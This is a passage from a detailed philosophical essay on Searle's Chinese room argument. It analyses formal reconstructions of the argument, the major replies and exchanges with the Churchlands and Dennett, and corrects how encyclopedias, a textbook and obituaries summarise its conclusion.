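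Cole's second premise rests on what Searle can imagine. Damper objects that running such a program from memory is so far beyond human experience that nobody knows what it would be like, and that readers fill in the missing details differently. Impracticality alone is not an objection, as even Hauser grants, because a claim about what a program guarantees in every possible situation has to cover impractical ones too. But a critic may still ask how Searle knows what would happen in such a situation.

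Hauser puts the three-premise derivation into symbols in two ways. P*x* means that *x* is a program of the right kind, F*x* that *x* is formal, S*x* that *x* has semantics, and M*x* that *x* is a mind. In the modal version, which uses "necessarily", a capital *X* stands for any property, and F applies to properties.

| Step | First-order version | Modal version |
|---|---|---|
| Programs are formal | ∀*x*(P*x* → F*x*) | F(P) |
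| Minds have semantics | ∀*x*(M*x* → S*x*) | □∀*x*(M*x* → S*x*) |
| Syntax is not sufficient for semantics | ¬∀*x*(F*x* → S*x*) | ∀*X*(F(*X*) → ¬□∀*x*(*Xx* → S*x*)) |
| So programs are not sufficient for minds | ¬∀*x*(P*x* → M*x*) | ¬□∀*x*(P*x* → M*x*) |

The first-order version is invalid. Its third line means only that some formal things lack semantics, and these might not be programs. They could be, to use Hauser's example, the uninterpreted symbol systems that logic teachers write on the board. An argument of the same form would conclude that not all surgeons have a medical license, because all surgeons are human, everyone with a license has had medical training, and not all humans have had medical training. The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the people without training could all be people who aren't surgeons.

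The modal version is valid. Being a program is a formal property, and no formal property guarantees semantics, so something could be a program and have no semantics. Minds always have semantics, so such a thing would not be a mind. Hauser accepts this reasoning but rejects the first premise, that being a program is a formal property, because of his objection about running programs. He took the modal reading from Searle, who explained in 1989 that he meant it was possible to have the program and not the mind. So the conclusion that Searle endorsed and Hauser attacks is that being a program does not guarantee being a mind.

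Hauser also considers strengthening the derivation to conclude that no program has semantics, as Searle's remarks about the robot might suggest. The third line would then have to be that *nothing* formal has semantics, or ∀*x*(F*x* → ¬S*x*). This is plainly false, since the sentences on a printed page have both syntax and semantics. The derivation therefore can't reach "not any" without a false premise.

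Anyone who trusts the thought experiment can make a shorter argument. If the man really runs the right program without the semantics, then programs don't suffice for semantics. Since minds have semantics, programs don't suffice for minds. Searle's longer derivation reaches no stronger a conclusion, and Hauser finds it odd that Searle offered it instead. Hauser also complains that Searle used the room to support the premise about syntax and, when critics doubted the room, used the premise to support the room.

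### A world where programs produce meaning

Cole notes that the argument may need the logic of possibility and necessity, and he cites a five-step version of this kind that Damper published in 2006. He lists Shaffer's *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) as a response to Damper's version, though the paper never mentions Damper and works directly from Searle's text. It sets out the argument in nine steps, six of which describe the story. The other three form an inference: if the story is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content; the story is possible; therefore, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

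Shaffer argues that the Chinese Room story doesn't establish the general claim that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning. He imagines a world much like ours, but with an additional law of nature by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world, the man in the room understands no Chinese because his system isn't rich enough, but a richer system would produce meaning. So the story can be true even if the general claim is false. Shaffer compares such meaning to liquidity, which emerges from molecules in the actual world.

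One possible answer is that the man's program need not be a poor one, because Searle allowed him any program you like. But in Shaffer's world, a richer program would produce understanding, so the story would end differently. Searle would have to say that our world is not like Shaffer's.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise. Scope is a matter of how much of a sentence a word like "necessarily" applies to, and it makes a large difference here:

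- ¬□∀*x*(R*x* → M*x*) says that in *some* possible situation, something runs the program without having a mind.
- □¬∀*x*(R*x* → M*x*) says that in *every* possible situation, something runs the program without having a mind.

If we take a program rich enough for his law, Shaffer's world is a counterexample to the claim about every situation, but not to the claim about some situation. A world without the extra law is also possible, where someone could run the same program and understand nothing. Searle's conclusion therefore survives if "sufficient" means sufficient in every possible situation.

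The conclusion is then less interesting to an engineer. Shaffer remarks in a note that his imagined world may be the actual one. If it is, every computer that ran a rich enough program would understand, even though the program would not guarantee understanding under different laws of nature. Hauser illustrates the same distinction with beheading, which doesn't logically guarantee death but is enough to cause it in practice. Running the right program may likewise be enough for thinking.

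Strong AI as Searle defined it would still be false, because thinking would require the law of nature as well as the running program. But Searle clearly meant to say more than this about our own world. He thought that a real person in a real room would understand no Chinese, whichever program he followed. To support that claim, he has to treat his verdict about the story as a guide to how our world works, and Shaffer objects that he gave no argument against meaning emerging from syntax.

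Simon and Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002, the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. They conceded that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the claim that a program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. They defended "empirical strong AI", the claim that it is *possible* to program a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. After discussing three actual programs, they called the evidence for this second claim overwhelming. Someone who disagrees with them has to dispute their criteria or their account of those programs, because empirical strong AI doesn't require that passing the Turing test guarantee understanding.

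## Checking whether a reply meets the argument

Searle concludes that running a program is not enough, by itself, for a mind. A critic can dispute this by arguing that the right program would be enough, or that the Chinese room doesn't show otherwise. Many critics have instead added cameras and limbs to the computer, or defended the possibility of thinking machines, which Searle accepted from the start.

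In the 1980 paper, Searle named and answered six replies that he had heard when he presented the argument. The table adds the virtual mind reply, which some of the published commentaries on the paper suggested.

| Reply | What its supporters say | How it bears on Searle's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does | Denies it |
| Virtual mind | Running the program may create a mind that is neither the man nor the system | Denies it |
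| Brain simulator | A program that simulated a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand Chinese | Denies it, for one kind of program |
| Robot | A computer that controlled a robot's body would understand | Changes the thesis |
| Many mansions | People will someday build devices with whatever causes a mind needs | Changes the thesis |
| Combination | A robot with a brain-simulating computer would have a mind | Denies it or changes the thesis, depending on the reason given |
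| Other minds | We judge other people by their behavior, so we must judge computers the same way | Usually defends something Searle did not deny |

### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the Chinese symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processor.

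Searle answered by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle argued that the system doesn't either. Searle was somewhat embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a man and bits of paper could together understand what the man alone does not.

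The answer seems to assume that if a person can't do something, no part of the person can do it either. The philosopher Jack Copeland denies this. He says that parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. He calls his objection the "logical reply" and distinguishes it from the systems reply, because he doesn't say that the room understands, only that the man's not understanding doesn't rule this out. Damper objects that the systems reply already covers this point if its supporters say only that the system *could* understand.

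Searle offers the room as a case in which the right program runs and nothing understands Chinese as a result. The modest version of the reply is enough to challenge this claim, because if something other than the man might understand Chinese, Searle has not yet shown that the room is such a case.

Searle considered the suggestion that the man who memorizes the rules contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are "not even remotely alike", because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the man, not the Chinese subsystem, knows about the squiggles. A critic will say that if the Chinese subsystem knows anything, it knows about hamburgers.

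Searle accused these critics of begging the question, or assuming what they had to prove. He had a point, since their only evidence was that the right program produced good answers, and the dispute is about whether that is enough for understanding. But he also begged the question when he described the Chinese subsystem as knowing only squiggles.

Searle also thought the systems reply implied that far too many things have minds. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, his stomach, heart and liver should understand things too. A supporter can answer that the stomach isn't running a program for answering questions about stories, especially if, as Chalmers holds, running a program requires a reliable pattern of causes.

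*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects instead that the major replies all address who or what in the room understands, but none defines understanding. It points out that someone could ask the room, in Chinese, to add any two numbers, and because there are infinitely many such questions, the rule book can't just list them with their answers. The paper proposes to measure how far a system generalizes beyond what it has memorized. The addition example helps in picturing the room, but Searle had already allowed the man any program, including one that can work out new sums. He would deny that "understanding" means generalizing well.

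### The virtual mind reply

Some critics suggest that running the program may create a further mind, much as a video game creates characters distinct from the console. This mind, rather than the whole system, would be what understands Chinese. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, suggested this in 1980, and so did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Searle's reply that he could memorize the rules does not obviously answer them, because if the program can create a second mind, it could do so inside his head without his knowing.

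David Cole argues for this reply by imagining specific questions and answers. Suppose that people outside the room ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will reflect whatever memories and opinions the programmers put into the database, not Searle's height or breakfast. Cole also imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language include a denial of any knowledge of the other. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole concludes that there would be two minds, neither of them Searle's.

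The virtual mind reply shows whose understanding it would be if there were any, which blocks Searle's step from "I don't understand" to "nothing here understands". But it doesn't establish that anything does understand. A novelist can invent two characters who know different languages, and nobody infers that the characters exist. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a man's rule-following without affecting his own consciousness. It may be implausible, but Searle claimed to have more than a judgment of plausibility.

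Cole says the claim at issue should be that a running computer *creates* understanding, not that the computer itself understands. This version still fits the thesis as Searle described it in 1990, when he wrote that some AI researchers believe they are "literally creating minds" by designing the right programs.

### Replies that change the thesis

In the robot reply, a computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it does something like perceiving, walking and hammering nails. Supporters of this reply say the robot would understand, even if Schank's computer doesn't. Children learn what a hamburger is by seeing and eating hamburgers, and perhaps a robot could learn in a similar way.

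Searle first noted that the robot reply tacitly gives up strong AI, because it requires causal relations with the world as well as symbol manipulation. He then argued that the additions wouldn't help. If he took the computer's place inside the robot, the camera would just give him more symbols to match, and he would still learn no Chinese.

A supporter can answer that the robot, not the man inside it, sees and acts. Cole imagines the robot smashing much of Tokyo while Searle, oblivious, works through his notebooks. We would not hold Searle responsible for the damage. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that a man who memorized the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon work out what the symbols meant. Crane acknowledges that this concedes Searle's main point, since the man would be learning from the world as well as from the symbols.

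Whether the robot reply changes the thesis depends on what counts as an input or output. Searle defined strong AI in terms of a program with "the right inputs and outputs". If these are strings of symbols, the camera is an addition. If the right input for "hamburger" includes light from actual hamburgers, the robot was part of the thesis all along. Damper gives the example of a computer that replaces a car's mechanical engine controls. It simulates the old controls, and with its sensors and outputs it also does their job. It is unsettled whether "computation" covers all of this or only the part inside the computer, and Damper doubts that anyone has a definition everybody would accept. Searle evidently had the narrower sense in mind, so anyone who uses the wider one is defending a different claim from the one he attacked.

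Supporters of the many mansions reply say that digital computers are only the present state of technology, and that later devices will have whatever causal processes a mind needs. Searle's only objection was that this redefines strong AI. The new claim isn't about programs, so his argument doesn't apply to it. Someone who gives this reply may disagree with Searle only about what to call such devices.

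### Replies that are harder to place

The brain simulator reply describes a program that copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle found this an odd proposal from a believer in strong AI, because the theory's appeal was that people could understand the mind without studying the brain. But the simulation is still a program, so anyone who says that running it would be enough for understanding denies Searle's conclusion.

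Searle answered the brain simulator reply by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with the valves in place of synapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this case has a different basis from the original. The man's ignorance of Chinese no longer matters much, because he is only helping the pipes to work, and the reader has to judge directly whether plumbing could understand.

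The encyclopedia also gives a variant of Pylyshyn's example of replacing brain cells with chips. Searle operates a patient's artificial neurons by radio from the Chinese room, and the patient, Otto, behaves as he always did. Many readers will think Otto still understands English. Searle could say this is because the brain's causal powers have survived, since the artificial neurons release real chemicals into what is left of Otto's brain. The example is therefore not a clear case of a program working by itself.

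The combination reply is about a robot controlled by the brain simulation, with the whole considered as a single system. Searle agreed that it would be rational to think this robot had a mind until we learned about its program. Someone who says that the program alone gives the robot a mind denies Searle's conclusion, while someone who says that it also needs the body has changed the thesis he was arguing against.

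Supporters of the other minds reply ask how we know that other people understand Chinese, if not by their behavior. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do. He said that this reply, like the many mansions reply, misses the point. It does miss his conclusion if its supporters claim only that a computer's behavior could be good evidence of a mind, because such evidence doesn't guarantee a mind. But some people use the reply to argue that the room itself must understand, which does contradict his conclusion.

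Searle's answer is also too short. He wrote that cognitive scientists presuppose that minds exist and that we can know about them, as physicists do with physical objects. But we can't simply presuppose that the visiting alien in the encyclopedia's example has a mind. We would have to go by its behavior, and it is fair to ask why a computer should be different.

The encyclopedia sorts the replies by how much they concede to Searle:

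- Supporters of the systems and virtual mind replies concede that the man doesn't understand, but not that nothing does.
- Supporters of the robot and brain simulator replies concede that running the program in the room creates no understanding, but think that some variation would.
- Other critics concede neither point, and the encyclopedia puts the other minds reply here.

This sorting shows how much of Searle's story a critic accepts, not whether the critic has answered his conclusion. A critic who makes the brain simulator reply, for example, can concede much about the original room and still hold that some program could be enough for understanding.

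A few critics think the man does understand Chinese. In a review of a 2002 collection of essays on the argument, Rapaport compares him to a beginner in a second language who laboriously works out what to say. The beginner may deny that he understands while a native speaker insists that he does, and Rapaport would trust the native speaker. But beginners usually know what at least some of their words mean, while the man in the room doesn't know what any of his symbols mean.

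### The 1990 exchange in *Scientific American*

The Churchlands called their reply "Could a Machine Think?", and Searle had already answered "yes" to that question in the first paragraph of his own article. But most of their reply is about whether a machine could think by manipulating symbols according to rules, an approach they called classical AI.

Programming a computer to respond as people do had seemed promising because of results by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. These results imply that a digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any function that rules can specify. If such a function describes how people respond to their surroundings, a computer can compute it, and researchers would only have to find the function and write the program.

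Churchland and Churchland nevertheless thought classical AI unlikely to succeed, because of how its programs had performed. Object-recognition programs took far longer than a brain does, even though signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer. Programs also needed huge stores of background knowledge, and the more they stored, the harder it became to find the relevant item. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had raised similar worries in 1972.

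The Churchlands had higher hopes for machines modeled on the brain. In a simple neural network, units in one layer send signals to units in the next through connections of different strengths. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the desired outputs. Many units work at the same time, and losing a few connections makes little difference. The Churchlands said such a network does not work by applying rules to symbols, so the Chinese room argument would not threaten it even if the argument were sound.

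### The luminous room

They did not think it was sound. To show what was wrong, they constructed an argument of the same form about light:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. Light is essentially luminous.
3. Forces alone do not constitute luminance and are not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism do not constitute light and are not sufficient for it.

In the accompanying story, a man in a dark room moves a magnet up and down. James Clerk Maxwell had suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, to produce visible waves. A critic at the time might have taken the darkness as a refutation of Maxwell, but the third premise is false, and the dark room is no evidence for it.

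The Churchlands thought that Searle's third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, might be false as well. They said it carried "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion and that he could not claim to know it was true, since only research into how minds work could settle that.

The parallel is not exact. The magnet does fill its room with electromagnetic waves, so in an exact parallel there would be some faint understanding in the Chinese room. But the Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They objected to his inference from this case to a claim about all programs.

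Searle overlooked this when he called the luminous room a variant of the systems reply. He mainly answered that light and symbols are not analogous, because symbols have no physical effects for scientists to investigate and the hardware's physical effects are irrelevant to strong AI.

### The Chinese gym

Searle extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the same operations as a network's units and connections. Together they answer Chinese questions correctly, but none of them knows any Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the whole group to learn what the words mean.

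Others had already described crowds acting as computers. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain.

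The Churchlands replied that it doesn't matter whether any man in Searle's gym understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that copying a brain with one person for every neuron and connection would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of over 10,000 earths, since a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections each. If somebody did build a faithful copy this way, the Churchlands thought we should assume that it would think, though they didn't regard this as certain.

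Searle granted that a big enough gym might have mental features that no man in it has, but he said this would have nothing to do with computation. One man could compute, a step at a time, anything that a network computes in parallel, and he would not understand Chinese as a result. Searle was therefore claiming to have proved only that the gym's computations would not be enough to give it a mind, not that it has none.

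### How far the two sides disagreed

| Question | Searle | The Churchlands |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Chinese room understand Chinese? | No | No |
| Is passing the Turing test enough for a mind? | No | No |
| Could people build a thinking machine? | Possibly | They see no reason in principle why not |
| Will classical AI produce one? | Not just by writing programs | Probably not, judging by its performance |
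| Do we know that syntax is not sufficient for semantics? | Yes, it is a logical truth | No |
| Does the argument apply to neural networks? | Yes, insofar as they compute | No |

Searle complained that the Churchlands took strong AI to be the claim that computers *might* turn out to think, rather than the claim that a computer with the right program *must* think. His complaint is fair if we go by their title and last sentence, where they call artificial intelligence in a massively parallel machine a "compelling and discernible prospect", a possibility Searle had not denied.

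The Churchlands' luminous room reply does meet Searle's argument on whether strong AI could be true. They wrote that manipulating symbols might *constitute* meaning, as electromagnetic waves constitute light. If it does, then any system that manipulates symbols in the right way must have meaning. Their "might" expresses doubt about whether strong AI is true, without making strong AI a weaker claim. Searle thought that strong AI could not be true, and the Churchlands thought that nobody was yet in a position to say so.

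The disagreement over networks is harder to judge because the Churchlands don't quite say which of two claims they are making. They cared about how a system computes, not just what it computes. They praised the engineer Carver Mead for building an artificial retina and cochlea out of chips that respond to real light and sound, which they contrasted with "mere simulations" on a small computer. They may have meant that a brain-like machine could think because of how its physical parts work together, and Searle could agree with that. Or they may have meant that anything running the same network would think, including one man working with a pencil, in which case Searle's argument applies.

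In "Could a Machine Think?" (Scientific American, January 1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland took Searle to hint that an artificial mind must copy the brain even in its biochemistry, and they called this almost surely too strong. But Searle had written in the same issue that a thinking system might be made of silicon, so they were criticizing a view he had rejected.

### Whether anybody held strong AI

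Critics, in turn, have complained that Searle misread them. Harnad, who mostly defends the argument, wrote that Searle's stated target was a position that nobody was quite willing to claim as their own.

Searle's example partly supports this complaint. Searle said in a footnote that Schank need not be committed to strong AI, and Schank, in his commentary, placed himself in the weak AI camp "with a will to move to the strong side". Schank agreed that none of his group's programs truly understood anything yet. In his view, it was the person who wrote the rules who understood Chinese in Searle's story. But Schank had been less careful two years earlier, in a paper whose title attributed understanding to the computer and whose text attributed it to the program.

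According to Damper, John Haugeland called Searle's version of strong AI a straw man. Haugeland argued that no serious AI researcher thinks syntax alone is sufficient for semantics. He held that a real program must also be something a physical system can carry out and people can interpret as meaningful. On this account, AI is a theory about which causal powers a mind needs, and Searle was wrong to suppose its defenders had forgotten about them.

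In a 1982 article for The New York Review of Books, Searle admitted that the theses he attacked were "seldom explicitly stated and defended", but he could quote people who came close. Newell had called the operation of a physical symbol system the essence of the mental. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett had published the statement that if minds come to exist in machines, their causal powers will derive from their design and programs, not from the substances they are made of. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, openly defended what he called the "Strong AI" claim, that suitably programmed computers can manipulate symbols that they themselves understand.

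So the claim that nobody held strong AI goes too far. But Sloman's claim is weaker than Searle's definition, because he wrote that programmed computers *can* understand, not that running the right program guarantees it. He also thought that whether machines *really* understand was a matter of definition.

### Sloman's two versions, and Rey's complaint

Sloman argued that both Searle and his critics had failed to distinguish two theses. The stronger thesis is that certain patterns of processes are enough for mental states, however those patterns come about. The weaker thesis also requires the processes to come about in the right sort of way. Sloman thought Searle was attacking the stronger thesis while most of his opponents were defending the weaker one.

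The difference matters because the man in the room follows the rules by choice. If he gets bored and stops, nothing else will carry out the next step. Someone who holds the weaker thesis can therefore say that the room has the right pattern but the wrong sort of mechanism. Fodor later made a similar argument: the symbols must cause one another without a person in between, so the man isn't running the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the criticisms.

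Whether the weaker thesis still counts as strong AI depends on what it means to run a program. If running one already requires a reliable mechanism, as Chalmers holds, then the weaker thesis may just be a more careful statement of strong AI. But if a mind needs some special kind of mechanism in addition to the right program, then defenders of the weaker thesis have accepted Searle's conclusion that the program is not enough by itself.

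In "Searle's Misunderstandings of Functionalism and Strong AI" (2002), Rey objected that passing the Turing test depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, while functionalists care about what happens in between. They define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Rey also thought that Searle's rule book was too much like a phrase book. According to Rapaport's review, Rey held that the rules would have to connect Chinese characters with the programs for all of a normal speaker's other mental processes. Rapaport adds that this would take several rule books, probably used by more than one person at the same time.

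Rey is right that a functionalist can reject the Turing test. It is less clear that Searle misunderstood the theory. His 1990 rule book, which matches symbols with symbols, does sound like a phrase book. But in 1980 he allowed his critics any program they liked, and he answered the brain simulator reply, which concerns only what happens between input and output. He could also put Rey's richer program in the room. Rey could then return to the systems reply, that the whole arrangement might understand Chinese even though no person in it does.

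### The 1982 exchange with Dennett

Searle's 1982 article was a review of *The Mind's I*, an anthology in which Hofstadter and Dennett had reprinted his paper and added a critical commentary. He attributed three theses to them: that a mind is just a program, that the biology of the brain is irrelevant to it, and that passing the Turing test proves that a system has mental states. He called the combination "strong AI". He did not need to include the third thesis, because a person could believe that the right program is enough for a mind without trusting the Turing test to detect one.

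Searle also accused them of fabricating a quotation. They had quoted him five times as saying "a few slips of paper" when he had written "bits of paper". Dennett replied in June, also in The New York Review of Books. He apologized for what he called an inadvertent mistake, but said it made no difference to their case. Searle thought it did, because their case relied on the enormous size of the program and the misquotation made him seem unaware of it.

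Dennett's more serious charge was that Searle "manifestly misunderstands the systems reply". Searle had written to him that no amount of paper would add to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had claimed it would; the claim was that the whole system has powers the man lacks. He suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He also pointed out that people enjoy pizza, and that it would be foolish to look for the part of a person that enjoys it.

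Searle answered that he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack. His objection was that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meanings to the symbols. He had said this in his review, before the story about memorizing the rules. But in 1980 he had argued that the system couldn't understand "because the system is just a part of him", so Dennett had some reason to think that the argument depended on the relation between parts and wholes. If it doesn't, the memorizing adds little, and Searle is relying on the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, which the room was supposed to support.

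Dennett agreed that a program has no causal powers of its own, but he wrote that a computer running one can control an oil refinery, and that this control is real, not simulated. He thought that anything with all the brain's "control powers" would have a mind, and he asked where the effects of any further powers could show up. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working differently inside. In the same way, two systems could control a body equally well though only one had a mind. This shows that such a difference is possible, but it doesn't answer Dennett's question, because anyone can open the locomotives and see what is different, while Searle could not say what to look for in a machine that might have a mind.

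Searle also took Dennett to accept that beer cans running the right program *must* be able to feel thirsty. Dennett hadn't said so in those words, but he thought that whatever duplicated the brain's control powers would give a body a mind. He also wrote that, as Searle himself admitted, even a beer-can machine could in principle duplicate those powers if it were fast enough. Searle's reading was therefore nearly right, as long as the beer cans are connected to a body. That condition makes Dennett's view resemble the robot reply, and a strict reader could say that Dennett, too, was defending more than a program.

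In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett counted seven criticisms he had published between 1980 and 1993, and complained that Searle had not addressed any specific one since their 1982 debate. Damper, who described himself as neutral, judged that Searle had certainly replied but had not obviously dealt with the main criticism. He added that Dennett had never made clear which criticism that was. The main criticism might be that the man who memorizes the rules does understand Chinese, that a second person inside him does, or that no human being could memorize them.

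## Checking summaries in reference works, the press and writing on language models

Most people learn about the Chinese room from a summary. A summary can be wrong about what is supposed to lack thought, why it is supposed to lack it, how strong the claim is, and which mental property the claim is about. Few summaries get all four wrong, and changing a few words usually corrects them.

### The Stanford Encyclopedia from 2004 to 2026

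David Cole has revised how he describes the argument in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry over more than twenty years. In 2004, he opened by calling the Chinese room "an argument against the possibility of true artificial intelligence". In 2015, he narrowed the conclusion to one about programming a computer, and in 2026 he kept that conclusion but used a stronger verb.

| Part of the entry | 2004 | 2015 | 2026 |
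|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, on AI | Against "true artificial intelligence" | Programming a computer "does not produce real understanding" | Programming a computer "could not produce real understanding" |
| Opening, on biology | Nothing | Minds must result from biological processes | Same as 2015 |
| Overview | Intended to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think | Same as 2004 | Same, with "now or in the future" added |
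| Later section | Does not purport to show that machines cannot think | Does not purport to show that no machine can think | Same as 2015 |

"True artificial intelligence" was a poor name for Searle's target. He allowed that people might someday build a device with the causal powers a mind needs, and most people would call that true artificial intelligence. A better opening would have been: "The Chinese room is an argument against the view that running the right program is enough for understanding."

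Changing "does not" to "could not" matters less than it seems to, because the sentence is about programming, and Searle did think that no program, however good, could produce understanding by itself. A strong verb is more misleading in the overview, which is about digital computers.

The overview and the later section are consistent. Even if no digital computer could think, some machines still could, since brains are machines. The later section therefore doesn't correct the overview. The overview conflicts with a different statement of Searle's, that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". A few words added at the end would correct it: "Searle intended to show that no digital computer understands language or thinks just because of the program it runs." Cole adds much the same qualification a few lines later by quoting Searle's phrase "solely on that basis".

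The sentence about biology, added after 2004, made the opening worse in one respect. The room shows nothing about what minds must be made of, and Searle left open whether silicon could produce a mind, but Cole presents the sentence as part of the argument's broader conclusion. A corrected version might read: "Minds result from whatever has the brain's power to produce them, and running a program does not by itself supply that power."

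### Other reference works

Larry Hauser's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens by calling the thought experiment a widely credited counter to claims that computers do, can, "or someday might" think. This accurately describes the argument's reputation. But Searle's argument is "a counter to the claim that any computer running the right program must be thinking", not to the claim that computers might someday think.

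Hauser adds that the argument rests on two key claims, that brains cause minds and that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. The case against strong AI needs only the second. A reader who thinks it needs both could easily suppose that the argument is partly about what brains are made of.

An older version of Wikipedia's *Chinese room* article begins more carefully. According to its first sentence, "a program cannot give a computer" a mind, understanding or consciousness. The introduction ends with the point that the argument applies only to digital computers running programs, not to machines in general.

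That first sentence is easy to misstate. "A computer executing a program cannot have a mind" denies a mind to everything that executes a program, which in Searle's broad sense of the words includes brains. "Executing a program is not enough to give a computer a mind" avoids the problem.

Later parts of the Wikipedia article are less careful. To explain the 1990 derivation, its editors argue that no program is a mind, because every mind has semantics and programs have none. Searle concluded only that programs are not *sufficient* for minds. The editors' stronger conclusion requires the false premise that nothing formal has semantics.

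The editors also use Turing completeness, an idea from computer science. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, given enough memory and time. The man with his rule book, pencil and filing cabinets is Turing complete, though very slow. The editors infer that if the room can't contain a Chinese-speaking mind, no other digital computer can contain a mind.

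This doesn't follow from Turing completeness, which concerns only what a system can compute. To draw a conclusion about minds, we also have to assume that having a mind depends only on the computation. Supporters of strong AI do assume this, which is why the room is a problem for them. Searle didn't, so he could say that the room lacks understanding and still leave open whether some computer has it because of its hardware. The inference would be sound if it ended with "then no other digital computer has a mind just because of what it computes."

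In the same article, the editors write that Searle thought consciousness and understanding require biological machinery found in brains. They support this by quoting his remark that "actual human mental phenomena" depend on the physical and chemical properties of actual human brains. But that remark is about human beings and is compatible with a Martian's mental phenomena depending on something else.

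Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, mostly sets the dispute aside. Wikipedia quotes an early edition as saying that most AI researchers "don't care about the strong AI hypothesis" as long as their programs work. In the 2021 edition, Russell and Norvig wrote that they were interested in programs that behave intelligently, and that making a machine conscious in exactly the way humans are was an additional project that they were not equipped to take on.

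The textbook is correct that an engineer can build a useful program without deciding whether Searle's argument succeeds. But the project Searle criticized in 1980 concerned understanding, not human consciousness, and some AI researchers had claimed to be carrying it out. A fair sentence for the textbook would be: "Searle's argument concerns whether a program is enough for understanding, and researchers can make programs behave intelligently without answering that question."

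### Obituaries

Obituaries usually gave the Chinese room a paragraph or two. Semafor wrote that it "argued that AI could never be conscious", which replaces programs with AI and understanding with consciousness, and "never" makes the claim too strong. But the next lines correctly explain the reasoning, which is that computers executing programs apply syntactic rules without true understanding, as the man in the room does.

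Mariam Awwad wrote in *John Searle (1932-2025)* (Philosophy Now, 2025) that Searle's example shows that genuine understanding requires more than computation, which is a good short statement of his conclusion. She added that understanding involves consciousness, "a quality unique to biological organisms", but Searle did not hold that only organisms could be conscious. She also described intentionality as something that minds have and material objects do not, whereas for Searle the brain is a material object, and beliefs and desires are features of it.

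*The Common Sense of John Searle*, an obituary in the religious magazine First Things, is harder to judge. It says that what computers do "can never amount to the operations of true intelligence". This is close to Searle's view that computing does not constitute thinking if "what computers do" means computing, but it's too strong if the phrase means everything that goes on in a computer. The obituary later suggests the stronger reading by saying that Searle rejected the thesis that computers "might exhibit genuine intelligence", where "might" is the wrong word, as it is in Hauser's opening.

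The philosopher Bhaskarjit Neog (2025), writing for the Indian news site Scroll, comes closest to stating the argument accurately. He describes its basic insight as "computational processes, however sophisticated, cannot generate genuine understanding", and adds that syntax must not be confused with semantics. He correctly identifies the argument's target, its ground and the mental property at issue. He omits only the qualifier "by themselves", which matters because a brain's processes can both fit a program and produce understanding.

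| Obituary | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|
| Semafor | Searle argued that running a program is not enough to make an AI system understand anything. |
| Awwad | Genuine understanding requires more than computation, and Searle left open what besides a brain could provide it. |
| First Things | Computing is not the same as thinking, so a computer does not think just because it computes. |
| Neog | Computational processes, however sophisticated, cannot generate genuine understanding by themselves. |

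Searle's own short statements could mislead in the same way. In the National Endowment for the Humanities' profile for his 2004 medal, he said that computers are useful but that "the computer does a model or a simulation of a process". Anyone who quoted only that could fairly cite him as saying that computers merely simulate. His next sentence was more exact: "The computer theory of the mind is a fallacy." There he rejected a theory about minds, and we can't infer from that what any particular computer lacks.

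### How "strong AI" changed its meaning

The term "strong AI" is one source of error, because Ray Kurzweil and other futurists came to use Searle's term for machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence. According to Wikipedia, Kurzweil was mainly concerned with how much intelligence a machine displays, which Searle's argument does not limit.

Someone who knows only the later meaning can be misled by a true sentence:

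1. Searle argued that strong AI is false.
2. Strong AI is AI that can do whatever people can do.
3. Therefore Searle argued that AI will never do whatever people can do.

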